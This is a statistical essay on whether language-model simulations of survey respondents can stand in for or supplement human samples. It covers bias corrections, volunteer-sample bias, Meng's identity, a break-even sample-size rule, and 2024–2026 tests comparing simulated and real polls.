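The correction has to account for how the sample was drawn. In a separate test, Wei and Zhu treated a full wave of the health survey as the population and repeatedly sampled a tenth of it, using predictions from a conventional statistical model. The largest bias was 0.049 standard deviations with no correction. Weighting the correction for the survey's design reduced this to 0.006, while correcting without weights raised it to 0.104.

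Conventional models trained on earlier waves of the same surveys gave far larger average gains than the language models did, at 7.5% for the opinion survey and 12.2% for the health survey. A language model is most useful when a question has no earlier waves, as with a new question about chatbots. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini predicted about as well as a conventional model trained on nearly 1,000 people's answers.

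Ordinary weighting can also achieve much of the same gain. In the running example, the developer could correct the surplus of users just as well without the model, by weighting the 500 people so that users counted for 40% of the sample. If a persona consists of age, sex and education, the developer could weight by those same traits. The model is more likely to improve on weighting when there are too many combinations of traits for 500 people to cover.

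Digital twins contain more information, but a developer only has twins of people it has interviewed. It could interview 1,000 randomly drawn people once, then put each new question to a random 300 of them and have the twins predict the answers of all 1,000, which statisticians call a two-phase design. If the correlation between predictions and answers were 0.6, the estimate would be about as precise as one from 400 answers without twins. The simple formula gives 470, which is too high here because the 1,000 are themselves only a sample. The weak results for GPT-4o's twins suggest that 0.6 may be optimistic.

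### Groups need their own corrections

A correction that is right for the whole population can be wrong for every group in it. In the running example, the model is 5 points too high for users and 10 points too high for non-users. Subtracting the average error of 8 points from both gives 52% and 32%, when the true figures are 55% and 30%. The estimated difference between the groups is therefore 20 points instead of 25. Mozer shows that collecting more human answers won't reduce this error, and recommends a separate correction for each group. The developer then needs enough people in each group to measure the model's error there.

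Krsteski and colleagues applied a single overall correction to the predictions of calorie intake. The error fell for six of the seven groups they examined, but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

### Putting people where the model is weakest

A developer with hundreds of questions can use predictions to decide how many people to ask about each. Ye and Yoganarasimhan derive a rule for this. If A is the variance left in a question after the best correction, c is the cost of one answer and w is the question's importance, the number of people to ask is proportional to:

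√(wA/c)

This is Neyman's rule for dividing a sample among strata, with the leftover variance in place of the ordinary variance. The researchers couldn't know A before asking people, so they trained a model on past surveys to predict it from a question's wording. Combining this allocation with the tuned correction cut average squared error by 11.4% instead of 3.6% in the behavioural-economics data, and by 10.5% instead of 1.5% in the political survey.

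Part of that improvement may have little to do with how well language models simulate people. Suppose a developer has 1,000 answers to divide between two proposed rules. One has 95% support and the other has 50%, and the model's predictions are useless for both. The allocation rule assigns about 300 people to the first and 700 to the second, which cuts the average squared error by about 13% compared with an even split. This reduction comes entirely from knowing that opinion on one proposed rule is lopsided. Still, a developer with a dataset like CoVal could use any reasonable forecast of which prompts need more people.

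The same idea works within a question. Gligorić suggests giving people a higher chance of selection when the model is less sure of their answers. The weights account for these unequal chances, so the estimate stays unbiased.

### When the human sample is made of volunteers

The proof that the model's errors cancel depends on random selection, and most collective-alignment projects use volunteers. With volunteers, the correction measures the model's average error among volunteers and applies it to everyone. The remaining bias is:

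volunteers' average gap (Y − f) − population's average gap (Y − f)

In the earlier example, the volunteers included too many AI users (64%, compared with 40% of adults), so 46% of the volunteers said yes. If the personas leave out AI use and the model predicts 48% for everyone, the correction is −2 points. The final estimate is then 46%, the same as the volunteers' figure, so it has their bias instead of the model's. If the personas include AI use, the model's average prediction is 52.8% for the volunteers and 48% for the country. The correction is −6.8 points and the estimate is 41.2%, which removes most of the bias.

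Wei and Zhu caution that, even with a random sample, the method doesn't correct for nonresponse or for people missing from the sampling frame unless the survey's weights already do.

Double-robust methods try to repair this by combining the volunteers with a random reference sample. The reference survey doesn't need to have asked the developer's question, but it must record the traits that matter, such as AI use. The analyst compares the two samples to estimate each volunteer's chance of taking part, pᵢ, and builds a model, m(x), that predicts answers from traits. The estimate is:

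Σ wⱼm(xⱼ)/Σ wⱼ + [Σ (Yᵢ − m(xᵢ))/pᵢ] / [Σ 1/pᵢ]

The first part averages the predictions over the reference sample, using its weights wⱼ. The second part averages the gap between the volunteers' answers and their predicted answers, weighted using their estimated chances of taking part. This is the difference estimator with estimated probabilities in place of known ones.

The method is "double-robust" because only one of the two models has to be right. If the participation model is right, the weighted volunteers resemble the population, so the average gap between their answers and the predictions corrects any errors in the predictions. If the prediction model is right, the gaps average zero for every type of person, so the weights don't matter. The table shows the estimates for the running example, where the true figure is 40%.

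| | Participation model is right | Volunteers count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts 55% for users, 30% for non-users | 40% | 40% |
| Predicts 48% for everyone | 40% | 46% |

Hullman and colleagues describe a version by Guerdan and colleagues that uses language models' predictions. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* adapts the approach for panels of simulated consumers and finds no universal minimum number of human answers. The number needed depends on factors including the response rate, how unequal the weights are and how much opinions vary.

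Using two models gives two chances to be right, but both rely on the same recorded traits. If volunteers differ from other people in some way that neither sample records, both models can be wrong at once. Such unrecorded traits may account for the unexplained differences between Prolific and Ipsos respondents.

A developer that can afford a small random sample can use volunteers more safely. It can train a model on the answers of 1,000 volunteers, use it to predict everyone's answers, and correct the predictions with the answers of 300 randomly drawn people. On self-rated health, Wei and Zhu's conventional model reached a correlation of 0.46 after training on 1,000 people from a random survey. With that correlation, the estimate would be about as precise as one from 380 randomly drawn people without a model, though the gain would probably be smaller for volunteers' opinions about chatbots.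 If the volunteers are unusual, the predictions will be worse and the gain smaller still, but the random sample will keep the volunteers' bias out of the estimate.

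## How much bias cancels the advantage of a larger sample

Supporters of the different designs disagree about how much bias a larger sample can make up for. Two formulas help answer this question. One breaks a survey's error into its parts, and the other converts a method's bias into an equivalent number of random respondents.

### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of any survey average is the product of three terms. The derivation is short. Number everyone in the target population from 1 to N. Let Yᵢ be 1 if person i would say yes and 0 otherwise, and let Rᵢ be 1 if the survey records that person's answer and 0 if it doesn't. Write f for the share of the population whose answers the survey records, P for the true yes share and E for the survey's yes share. Taking averages over the whole population:

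E = (average of RᵢYᵢ) / f

Subtracting P from both sides gives:

E − P = (average of RᵢYᵢ − f × P) / f

The top of this fraction is the covariance between R and Y, which equals their correlation multiplied by their two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Write r for the correlation and σ for the standard deviation of Y, and the result is:

E − P = r × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

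The first term, r, is the correlation between taking part in the survey and saying yes, called the selection correlation. The middle term depends on how much of the population the survey missed, and it falls to zero in a complete census. The last term, σ, measures how divided the population is, and for a yes-or-no question it is at most 0.5. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds for volunteer samples as well as random ones.

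A very small correlation can bias a sample by several percentage points. In the earlier example, 40% of a country's adults would say yes to the running question, but 46% of the volunteers do. If the country has 10 million adults and 1,000 of them volunteer, r is only about 0.0012. People who would say yes are then 28% more likely to take part than people who would say no. In a simple random sample, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 1/√N, or 0.0003 here.

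The surveyor can't estimate r from the survey, because R is 1 for everyone in it. Meng estimated it for the 2016 US presidential election by comparing a large poll with the result. The correlation between answering the poll and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. With the same correlation, a poll of 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400.

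Meng also derives a "Law of Large Populations" from the identity. If r stays the same, a survey's error grows with the square root of the population's size, relative to the chance error of a random sample of the same size. The earlier finding that population size hardly matters applies to random samples. A 1,000-person volunteer survey doesn't necessarily get worse as a company gains users. If people who would say yes are always 28% more likely to take part, the error is 6 points in a town or across a billion users, and r shrinks as the population grows. The law matters when the sample grows along with the population, because the chance error then shrinks and the bias doesn't.

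*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) shows this pattern across American states by comparing a large 2024 survey with the presidential results. In small states such as Vermont and Wyoming, the errors in Trump's share were within the range expected from chance. In the states with the biggest samples, such as California and Texas, the errors were more than ten times as large as a typical chance error.

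### The vaccination surveys of 2021

In early 2021, three surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared the results with the official count of first doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and found that the smallest survey was the most accurate.

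| Survey | Average number of responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

In April the Facebook survey was less accurate than a simple random sample of 10 people would typically be. Its margin of error was too small to see on a graph. The 95% confidence intervals from Axios-Ipsos contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves.

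Both large surveys invited people at random. One drew its sample from active Facebook users, and the other from households for which the Census Bureau had a mobile number or email address. The bias came from the people missing from those lists and from the people who didn't respond. Axios-Ipsos used a panel recruited by post from a nearly complete address list, and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none.

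Weighting explains only part of the difference. Adults with no education beyond high school made up 39% of the population but 21% of the weighted Facebook sample, because that survey didn't weight by education. The Census Bureau did weight by education and race, but its estimate was still more than 10 points too high in late May. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did, its estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey in the same period.

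Making a survey smaller does not make it more accurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the CDC's figure. A developer who surveys 1,000 badly recruited volunteers has both a small sample and the bias of a Facebook-style survey.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a response from the researchers behind the Facebook survey, agrees that large biased datasets call for caution. It objects that the selection correlation leaves out errors unrelated to who takes part, since some respondents may have said they were vaccinated when they weren't. Bradley and colleagues accept that their calculation includes such errors, so their r is better understood as a general index of data quality than as a literal correlation. The survey's error is still 17 points, but selection may not explain all of it.

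The Facebook researchers also said they designed the survey mainly to compare places, groups and dates. A constant bias would cancel out in such comparisons, but the survey's bias grew from a few points in January to 17 points in May, so it overstated the speed of vaccination too. A developer that uses the same volunteer panel to track opinion about its chatbot could make the same mistake if, say, enthusiasts become more eager to take part.

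### Splitting the error of a simulation

Meng's identity applies when the recorded answers are true. A simulation records nobody's answer, so R is 0 for everyone and the correlation is undefined. One could still put a simulation's error into the formula and solve for r, but the result would be meaningless because it would depend on how many answers the model generated. For an 8-point error in a country of 10 million, r would be 0.0016 with 1,000 simulated answers and 0.016 with 100,000.

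*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* gives a more useful split, into the wrong "who" and the wrong "what". Suppose type j makes up a share pⱼ of the population and a share sⱼ of the personas. Let θⱼ be the share of real people of that type who would say yes, and qⱼ the share that the model predicts. Then:

simulated share − true share = Σ(sⱼ − pⱼ)θⱼ + Σ sⱼ(qⱼ − θⱼ)

The first sum is the error from having the wrong mix of personas, and the second is the error in the predicted answers.

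The model in the running example predicts 60% for users and 40% for non-users. If 64% of the personas are users, instead of the correct 40%, the simulation gives 52.8%, which is 12.8 points too high. The wrong mix accounts for 6 points of this error and the wrong predictions for 6.8. Reweighting the personas to match the population lowers the estimate to 48%, which is still 8 points too high.

### The break-even rule

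Selection bias and prediction bias have different causes, but the same arithmetic shows how many people each one cancels. On an evenly split question, the mean squared error of a simple random sample of n people is 0.25/n. A method with a fixed bias b and almost no chance variation has a mean squared error of b². The two are equally accurate when:

n = 0.25 / b²

With a bias of 8 points (b = 0.08), n is 39. Halving the bias makes the method equivalent to a random sample four times as large. Meng's formula for effective sample size reduces to the same rule.

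The rule assumes an unbiased random sample. The last column of the table shows how many people a random panel would need if it had a bias of 2.5 points, the realistic figure used earlier.

| Bias of the method | Perfect random sample that matches it | Random panel with 2.5 points of bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 625 | can't match it at any size |
| 4 points | 156 | 256 |
| 5 points | 100 | 133 |
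| 8 points | 39 | 43 |
| 10 points | 25 | 27 |

A realistic panel does nearly as well as a perfect one against a method with a large bias, but it can't be more accurate than a method with a bias of 2 points. The case for random sampling therefore depends on the alternatives having biases clearly above 2 or 3 points.

This hypothetical comparison uses a question on which the population is evenly split. The random sample is unbiased. The volunteer sample has 5 points of bias after weighting, and the weights multiply its sampling variance by 1.5.

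| Design | Bias (points) | Chance variation (points) | Typical total error (points) | Worth in random respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random people | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 100 |
| 1,000 volunteers | 5 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 87 |
| Simulation with a smaller bias | 4 | almost 0 | 4.0 | 156 |
| Simulation with a larger bias | 8 | almost 0 | 8.0 | 39 |

The simulation is more accurate than both human samples if its bias is 4 points and less accurate than both if its bias is 8. Recruiting 10,000 volunteers instead of 1,000 would reduce their total error only from 5.4 points to just over 5.0, so they still wouldn't be more accurate than 100 randomly selected people.

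Applying the rule to a method's average bias can overstate its accuracy, because bias usually varies between questions and squaring gives large errors more weight. Suppose a model is exactly right on half of a developer's questions and 8 points off on the other half. Its average bias is 4 points, which corresponds to a random sample of 156 people, but across these questions the model is only as accurate as a sample of 78. The equivalent sample is also smaller when opinion is lopsided, because a random sample is more accurate when nearly everyone agrees. If only 10% of people would say yes to a question, a 4-point bias corresponds to a sample of 56.

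The rule also applies to each question separately. Suppose a developer wants to know the average level of support across 100 proposed rules, and asks 17 different random people about each. Each result has a typical error of 12 points, but the average of all 100 has a typical error of only 1.2, because the chance errors mostly cancel. A simulation that is 6 points too high on every rule has half the typical error of the samples on each rule, but its average is still 6 points too high, which is five times the typical error of the samples' average.

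### How many people a language model is worth

The break-even rule is useful only if the developer has some idea of the bias. The developer can estimate it by testing the model on questions that real people have already answered. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, use such questions to decide how many simulated answers a researcher may count. The current version, from June 2026, expands the work described earlier on limiting simulated answers.

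For each old question, the researcher has the model produce a large number of simulated answers. Using only the first k of them, the researcher calculates an interval around the simulated yes share:

simulated share ± 1.96 × s × √(C/k)

Here s is the standard deviation of the simulated answers, and C is a number above 1 that widens the interval to allow for the model's bias. The researcher then checks whether the interval contains the share of real people who said yes, and repeats this for every old question and every value of k. When k is small, the interval is so wide that it nearly always contains the real share, but as k grows, the interval narrows around the model's own answer and eventually misses the real share whenever the model is biased.

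For a 95% target, the researcher picks the largest k at which the intervals miss on no more than 2.5% of the old questions, provided every smaller k also passes. The limit is 2.5% rather than 5% because the researcher can check the intervals only against a sample of real people. When an interval misses the true share, there is about an even chance that the sample's share lies even further outside the interval, so that the researcher sees the miss. The observed miss rate is therefore at least about half the true rate.

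Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting interval for a new question contains the true share with a probability of at least about:

95% − √(2/m)

where m is the number of old questions. With 231 old questions the guarantee is about 86%, although coverage in the experiments was close to the target. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, because a bad model simply gets a smaller k and a wider interval.

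But the coverage guarantee applies only if the old and new questions are drawn at random from the same pool, and it is an average over that pool. Intervals that always contain the true value for nine-tenths of the questions, and contain it half the time for the rest, have 95% coverage overall. A developer whose questions about chatbots all belong to the difficult tenth would have 50% coverage without knowing it.

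*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) describes an alternative in which the researcher counts all the simulated answers, then widens the interval according to the model's errors on past questions. This method also depends on the past questions being similar to the new one.

Huang and colleagues interpret k/C as the number of people the model is equivalent to. They imagine that the model contains a hidden group of randomly chosen people and passes each question to one of them. Even a million queries would then reveal only the group's average opinion. They call this a "Mechanical Turk", after an 18th-century chess machine with a human player inside.

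The study tested eight models on 385 opinion questions from Pew's American panel and 412 multiple-choice mathematics questions that pupils had answered on an educational website. On the opinion questions, GPT-4o did best and was worth about 58 people. On the mathematics questions, where the task was to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, every model was worth around 20 people or fewer.

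GPT-4o is less accurate than 58 random people, whose typical error on an evenly split question would be 6.6 points. The experiments make it look more accurate because they used a cautious type of interval, which works at any sample size but is much wider than the standard one. Answers to the opinion questions ran from −1 to 1. For 58 people, the cautious interval extends at least 0.35 either way, while a standard 95% interval extends about 0.15 if the answers have a standard deviation of 0.6.

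The average of 58 real people would nearly always be much closer to the truth than the edge of the cautious interval is. GPT-4o's average lacks this margin, because the method keeps adding simulated answers until the interval is only just wide enough to include the truth. A rough calculation suggests that GPT-4o's typical error was as large as that of an average of perhaps 10 real people or fewer.

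The mathematics scores call for even more caution. A simulator that tossed a coin for every pupil would score about 40 under the published formula, because its interval would run from 0% to 100%. The models scored half that or less. These scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than as literal numbers of people.

The eight models are also old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the newest, GPT-5 mini, from 2025. No comparable figure seems to exist yet for the strongest models of late 2026, and the more recent evidence is mixed. In *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference*, Huang and Wang (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini on 235 World Values Survey questions and found that GPT-4o matched people better. GPT-5 mini is a small model, so this doesn't show that newer models are generally worse.

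*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) scores 37 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, on how well their answers reproduce the statistical properties of real survey data. The best model scored 0.81, about the same as a conventional statistical model fitted to other respondents (0.82), while the same people's real answers scored 0.89. The study doesn't estimate how many human respondents a model's answers are equivalent to, but it concludes that its results don't support replacing a human sample.

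Another recent measure has a similar name but concerns predictions about individuals. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, estimated how many real people's data a conventional machine-learning model needs to predict individuals as well as a language model does. It needed data from about 20 people for hourly wages and 600 for home ownership. A language model equivalent to 600 people on this measure could still get the national average wrong. If it were off by 8 points, then by the break-even rule it would estimate that average only as well as a random sample of 39 people.

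### Seventeen raters or a model

OpenAI's CoVal dataset has an average of 16.7 people per prompt, which is below GPT-4o's figure of 58. For several reasons, this doesn't show that replacing the human raters with a two-year-old model could improve the results.

Most basically, 58 doesn't measure typical error. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, 17 random people have a typical error of about 12 points, so a model beats them if its typical error on that kind of question is below 12. This is a lenient threshold, but in studies described earlier some simulations met it and others didn't, and GPT-4o doesn't meet it if it is really worth about 10 people.

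The comparison also assumes that the model predicts views on chatbot behaviour as well as it predicts answers to Pew's questions. CoVal participants came from 19 countries and ranked whole responses, whereas Pew asked Americans to choose from a list of options. A developer would have to repeat the calibration on questions like its own, with enough real answers to each.

The raters are volunteers, so they are biased too, but with so few of them the bias adds little to the error. With 5 points of bias, 17 volunteers are about as accurate as a random sample of 14 people. Most of their error is chance error, which the developer can reduce by asking about fewer prompts. CoVal's participants supplied about 16,500 sets of judgements. Spread over 100 prompts instead of 986, that would be 165 people per prompt, about as accurate as a random sample of 52 after allowing for 5 points of bias and the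 same weighting penalty as before.

A developer could also average the two sources instead of choosing between them. If a model's bias is typically b, and is as likely to be too high as too low, the best weighted average of n random people and the model is worth:

n + 0.25/b²

With 17 people and a typical bias of 8 points, the total is 17 + 39 = 56. This is a much bigger proportional gain than the correction methods in the previous section usually achieve, but the result is no longer unbiased on any particular question. The model also gets about 70% of the weight, so the estimate is mostly a prediction. With 500 people, the same model would raise the total only to 539.

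Huang and Wang developed a method for choosing this weight from past questions and tested it with 10, 30 and 50 real answers per question. The intervals for the combined data met their 90% target on average. They were 42% to 53% narrower than intervals from 10 or 30 people alone, and 34% to 44% narrower than those from 50.

These gains look larger than they are because the comparison again used cautious intervals. With 10 real answers, the human-only interval covers almost the whole answer scale, which leaves plenty of room to narrow it. With 50, even an interval 40% narrower than the cautious one would be more than twice as wide as a standard interval from the 50 people alone, assuming the same spread of answers as before. A developer with 17 raters per prompt could probably gain something from adding a model, but how much depends on the model's typical error on questions about AI behaviour.

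## How far simulated respondents miss real survey results

Several recent tests provide error figures that can be used in the break-even rule. In 2026 Pew Research Center, Verasight and Prolific each compared simulated answers with real results, and all three concluded that simulation isn't a substitute for asking people.

In Pew's September study, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality polls and found that the twins did "a poor job". The results also depended on which AI model supplied the answers, which is awkward for a developer that has to pick a model before it knows which one suits its question.

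*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same Pew report, describes twins that made some answers look nearly universal and exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. Suchecki and Florès's European simulation had also overused a single answer.

None of the three organisations is a neutral judge. Verasight and Prolific sell access to human respondents. Pew is a non-profit, but it runs its own human panel and says speaking to people is "essential to measuring public opinion".

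Many of these tests report an average absolute error, which is the average size of the misses regardless of their direction. Pew Research Center (2023) uses the example of Donald Trump's share of the 2020 vote, which was 47%. If one survey puts it at 42% and another at 49%, they miss by 5 and 2 points, so their average absolute error is 3.5 points. Their root-mean-square error is slightly higher, at 3.8.

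### Forecasting elections that hadn't happened

A language model's training data may include the results it is tested on predicting. Verasight's first report on simulated polling mentions a 2024 study whose simulated voters picked the winner of the 2020 presidential election, with state results that correlated above 0.9 with the real ones. But newspapers had published those results years earlier. A high correlation can also hide a large error, since a simulation that was 10 points too Republican in every state would have a correlation of exactly 1.

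Suppose a researcher tests a model on 100 old survey questions. The published results for 60 of them were in the model's training data, and its estimates for those are off by 1 point on average. Its estimates for the other 40 are off by 10 points, so its average error across all 100 is 4.6 points. On a new question, the researcher should expect an error of about 10 points, because no results have been published for the model to train on. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) raises the same concern about the early successes of digital twins, which came from a narrow set of known surveys and experiments that may have been in the models' training data.

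A forecast of a future event removes this doubt. It also stops researchers from adjusting their prompts until the simulated result matches the known one, which is easy to do unintentionally.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes a test of this kind on 14 competitive Senate races. The researchers adjusted a dataset of 21 million combinations of traits to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification, then drew 1,000 personas from it for each state. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each party. Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and later compared both the forecasts and averages of real polls from the same date with the preliminary returns. The table shows the errors in the margin between the two main parties.

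| | Simulated respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (root-mean-square) error | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Typical error after removing that lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The third row is calculated from the first two using the formula for mean squared error. Nearly half of the simulation's squared error came from leaning too Republican across the board. Without that lean, the two methods are fairly close.

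Some of that lean may have come from voters moving towards the Democrats in the last five weeks, which would make both methods look too Republican even if they had described opinion perfectly on the day of the forecast. Because such a shift would affect both methods, the difference between them is more informative than either error alone.

The difference isn't conclusive, though, because fourteen races that share one national mood are a small test, and a few unusual results could account for much of the gap. The number of winners called correctly is even weaker evidence, since tossing a coin for each race would get nine or more right about 21% of the time.

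To compare this result with the others, we need to convert the error in the margin to an error in each party's share. In a two-party contest, every point one party gains is a point the other loses, so an error of 8.3 points in the margin is an error of about 4.2 points in each share. By the break-even rule, that is about as accurate as asking 145 randomly chosen voters in each state. The polling averages are about as accurate as asking 244 voters in each state.

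This is a respectable performance for a method that interviewed nobody about these races, but the conditions were very favorable. The personas came from a table that already matched the last election, and past votes predict future ones very well. The results can't have been in the model's training data, but early polls of the same races may have been. Verasight calls elections "arguably a best-case scenario" for simulation.

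Verasight also had the simulation answer several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey that had not yet published its results. Comparing the simulated answers with those results, once they are published, should provide a harder test.

### Asking the model for the total

A researcher can estimate a population's answers by simulating each person or by asking a model how the population would divide. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports on a Prolific study that compared the two methods. The researchers surveyed 996 Americans on political opinions and consumer questions, using an online sample matched to the population on politics, and had an AI interview them. They then tried to reproduce the survey results with increasingly detailed simulations.

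When the model simulated 996 people from their demographic traits, its error was roughly three times as large as when it was asked once for the overall distribution, with no information about the respondents. Andrew Gordon, who led the study, explains that the personas converged on stereotyped answers.

If 60% of every demographic group would answer yes to a question, yes is the most likely answer for every persona. A model that estimates this correctly but always gives the most likely answer will produce a simulated result of 100% yes, which is 40 points too high. It could avoid this error by answering yes for only 60% of the personas, but in practice models often give the most likely answer much more often than people do.

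The same mechanism explains why the method that was worst at reproducing the distribution was among the best at identifying the most popular answer. In the example above, the simulation identifies the most popular answer but gets its share badly wrong. The share matters to a developer because a rule with 60% support and a rule with 100% support call for different decisions. Anyone who judges a simulation by how often it identifies the most popular answer may therefore pick the wrong method.

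Asking each persona for a probability instead of a single answer cut the error by 35% to 48%. If the same reduction applied to the demographic personas, their error would still be 1.6 to 2 times that of the single direct question. Adding each person's interview transcript recovered about half of the missing variation in the answers, but still did no better than the direct question. Multilevel regression with poststratification didn't reduce the remaining error, which came from the model's answers rather than the mix of people.

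Imam's European results are consistent with this. When Imam asked Claude directly how groups would answer, its predictions were better than those of a model trained specifically on survey data. A developer considering an elaborate set of personas should therefore first test whether they improve on the model's direct guess, which takes almost no effort to get.

### Verasight's earlier tests

Verasight has been running such tests since 2025, with newer models and more elaborate simulations each time. The table gives the main results.

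| Test | Model | Simulated people | Questions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4o-mini | 1,500 | 3 | about 4 points on Trump's approval |
| Range of topics | GPT-5.2 | 2,000 | 52 | 14.5 points per answer option |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 1,000 | 16 | 6.6 points on average |
| Senate races | GPT-6-sol | 1,000 per state | 14 races | 4.2 points in each party's share |

The rows don't show how much the models improved, because the questions changed too, and the error depends a lot on the question. In the first test, the simulation missed Trump's approval rating by about 4 points, only slightly more than two real polls might differ by chance. But it put the wrong side ahead on whether to limit local zoning rules so that more homes could be built.

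The size of the error also depended on the model. The first report tried several OpenAI models, and their errors on Trump's approval and the vote for Congress ranged from 4 to 23 points, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). Even the best model almost never answered "don't know", which about 3% of real people chose.

In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, the researchers tried to fix this with a better model, GPT-5, and more information about each person, including their voting record and their view of Trump's tariffs. The estimate of the congressional vote improved, the estimate of Trump's approval got worse, and the estimates on immigration stayed far off. As Morris and colleagues point out, extra information reliably helps a statistical model because fitting the model to real answers shows how much each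 trait matters. A language model has to guess this.

The 14.5-point error comes from a broader test in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* Morris and Leff invited other researchers to submit questions, then put the questions to 2,000 US adults and a matched set of simulated respondents. The topics included health care, education and technology. Morris and Leff left questions that allowed several answers out of their main analysis because the simulation did so badly on them.

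An average error per option is hard to interpret when questions have many options. The 52 questions had 305 options, or about six each, so an average miss of 14.5 points per option adds up to 85 points per question. That total counts each misplaced answer twice, once in the option with too many answers and once in the option with too few. About 43% of the simulated answers would therefore have to change to match the real ones.

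Someone who knew nothing about a six-option question could guess that the answers split equally between the options. This baseline would be as far off as the simulation only if about 60% of people chose the same option, or if two options shared about 77% of the answers. Some questions are that lopsided, but on many others the equal split would probably have done better than GPT-5.2.

For the June 2026 test, Verasight tried to build the best simulation it could. The researchers drew the profiles of 1,000 real people from census data. They then used regressions on about 15,000 of Verasight's own interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, past vote, view of their finances and news habits. GPT-5.4 then estimated the probability of each answer to 16 questions. The interviews alone would cost $65,000 to $70,000, so such a simulation is cheap only if a company already has the data or plans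 to reuse it many times.

The average error was 6.6 points. The simulation missed by 9.2 points on deportation policy, 8.8 on statehood for Washington, DC, and 11.0 on the federal budget. On an evenly divided yes-or-no question, a real random poll of 1,000 people misses by an average of about 1.3 points through chance.

Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7, as the theory predicts. A bias of 6.7 points and a chance variation of 1.3 points combine to a total error of 6.8, so removing all the chance variation would reduce the error by only 0.1 points.

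Two changes did help. The first was to have the model reason through each persona's politics, background and media habits before answering, which cut the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. The second was to have the model research the topic and estimate the national result directly, then shift every persona's probabilities until the simulated total was halfway between its original value and the direct estimate. If the personas gave 60% and the direct estimate was 50%, the final figure would be 55%. The second change fits with what Prolific found about direct questions, but it means part of the answer no longer comes from the simulated people.

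Morris and colleagues divide the 6.6 points into 3.6 from errors in the personas' predicted attitudes and about 3.0 from the language model. That division is probably too kind to the model. Errors from unrelated sources combine through their squares, so if 3.6 points came from the attitudes, the model's part would be roughly:

√(6.6² − 3.6²) ≈ 5.5 points

On this reckoning, perfect information about each person's politics would reduce the total error only from 6.6 points to about 5.5.

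### A warning from 2024

Bisbee and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first careful tests in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo personas copied from participants in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies and asked it how each persona would feel about social and political groups. The overall averages were close to those of the real participants.

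But the simulated answers varied far less than the real ones, so any margin of error calculated from them is too small. If their spread is half the real one, a simulation of 1,000 people will look as precise as a survey of 4,000.

The same prompt also gave different results over three months. A developer that repeated a simulated survey every quarter couldn't tell a change in public opinion from a change in the model, unless it used the same version each time. But that version's training data would become increasingly out of date.

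Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) complain that later researchers have generally cited this study as evidence that simulation works, presumably because of the averages. They also tested models on a wide range of issues and found them better than guessing but not accurate enough to rely on.

### Accuracy about individuals

Several of the more favourable studies instead measure how often a simulated respondent gives the same answer as the real person it copies. González-Bustamante and colleagues used this measure in their Chilean study and found high accuracy on trust in institutions. They tested 128 combinations of prompt, model and question, and GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick did about equally well on trust.

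Kinzinger (2026) built digital twins from a long-running German household survey, and the best version matched 78.8% of the answers that the twins hadn't seen. Having the model think before answering didn't raise this figure. Kinzinger argues that the limits on using twins for market research are now practical, such as how many survey answers each twin has to draw on and which model the researcher chooses.

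This kind of accuracy puts only a loose limit on the error in a population's average. On a yes-or-no question, write a for the share of people whose answers the simulation gets right. The mistakes are of two types, people who say no but whose twins say yes, and people who say yes but whose twins say no. Then:

share of false yeses + share of false noes = 1 − a

error in the total = share of false yeses − share of false noes

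The error in the total therefore can't exceed 1 − a, and it is zero if the two types of mistake balance. A simulation that is 90% accurate could be anywhere from exactly right about the population to 10 points off, and one that is 78.8% accurate could be up to about 21 points off.

The worst case is a model that gives everyone the majority answer, as in the earlier example of distrust in political parties, because all its mistakes are in the same direction. If 10% of people hold the minority view, its estimate for the population is wrong by the full 10 percentage points.

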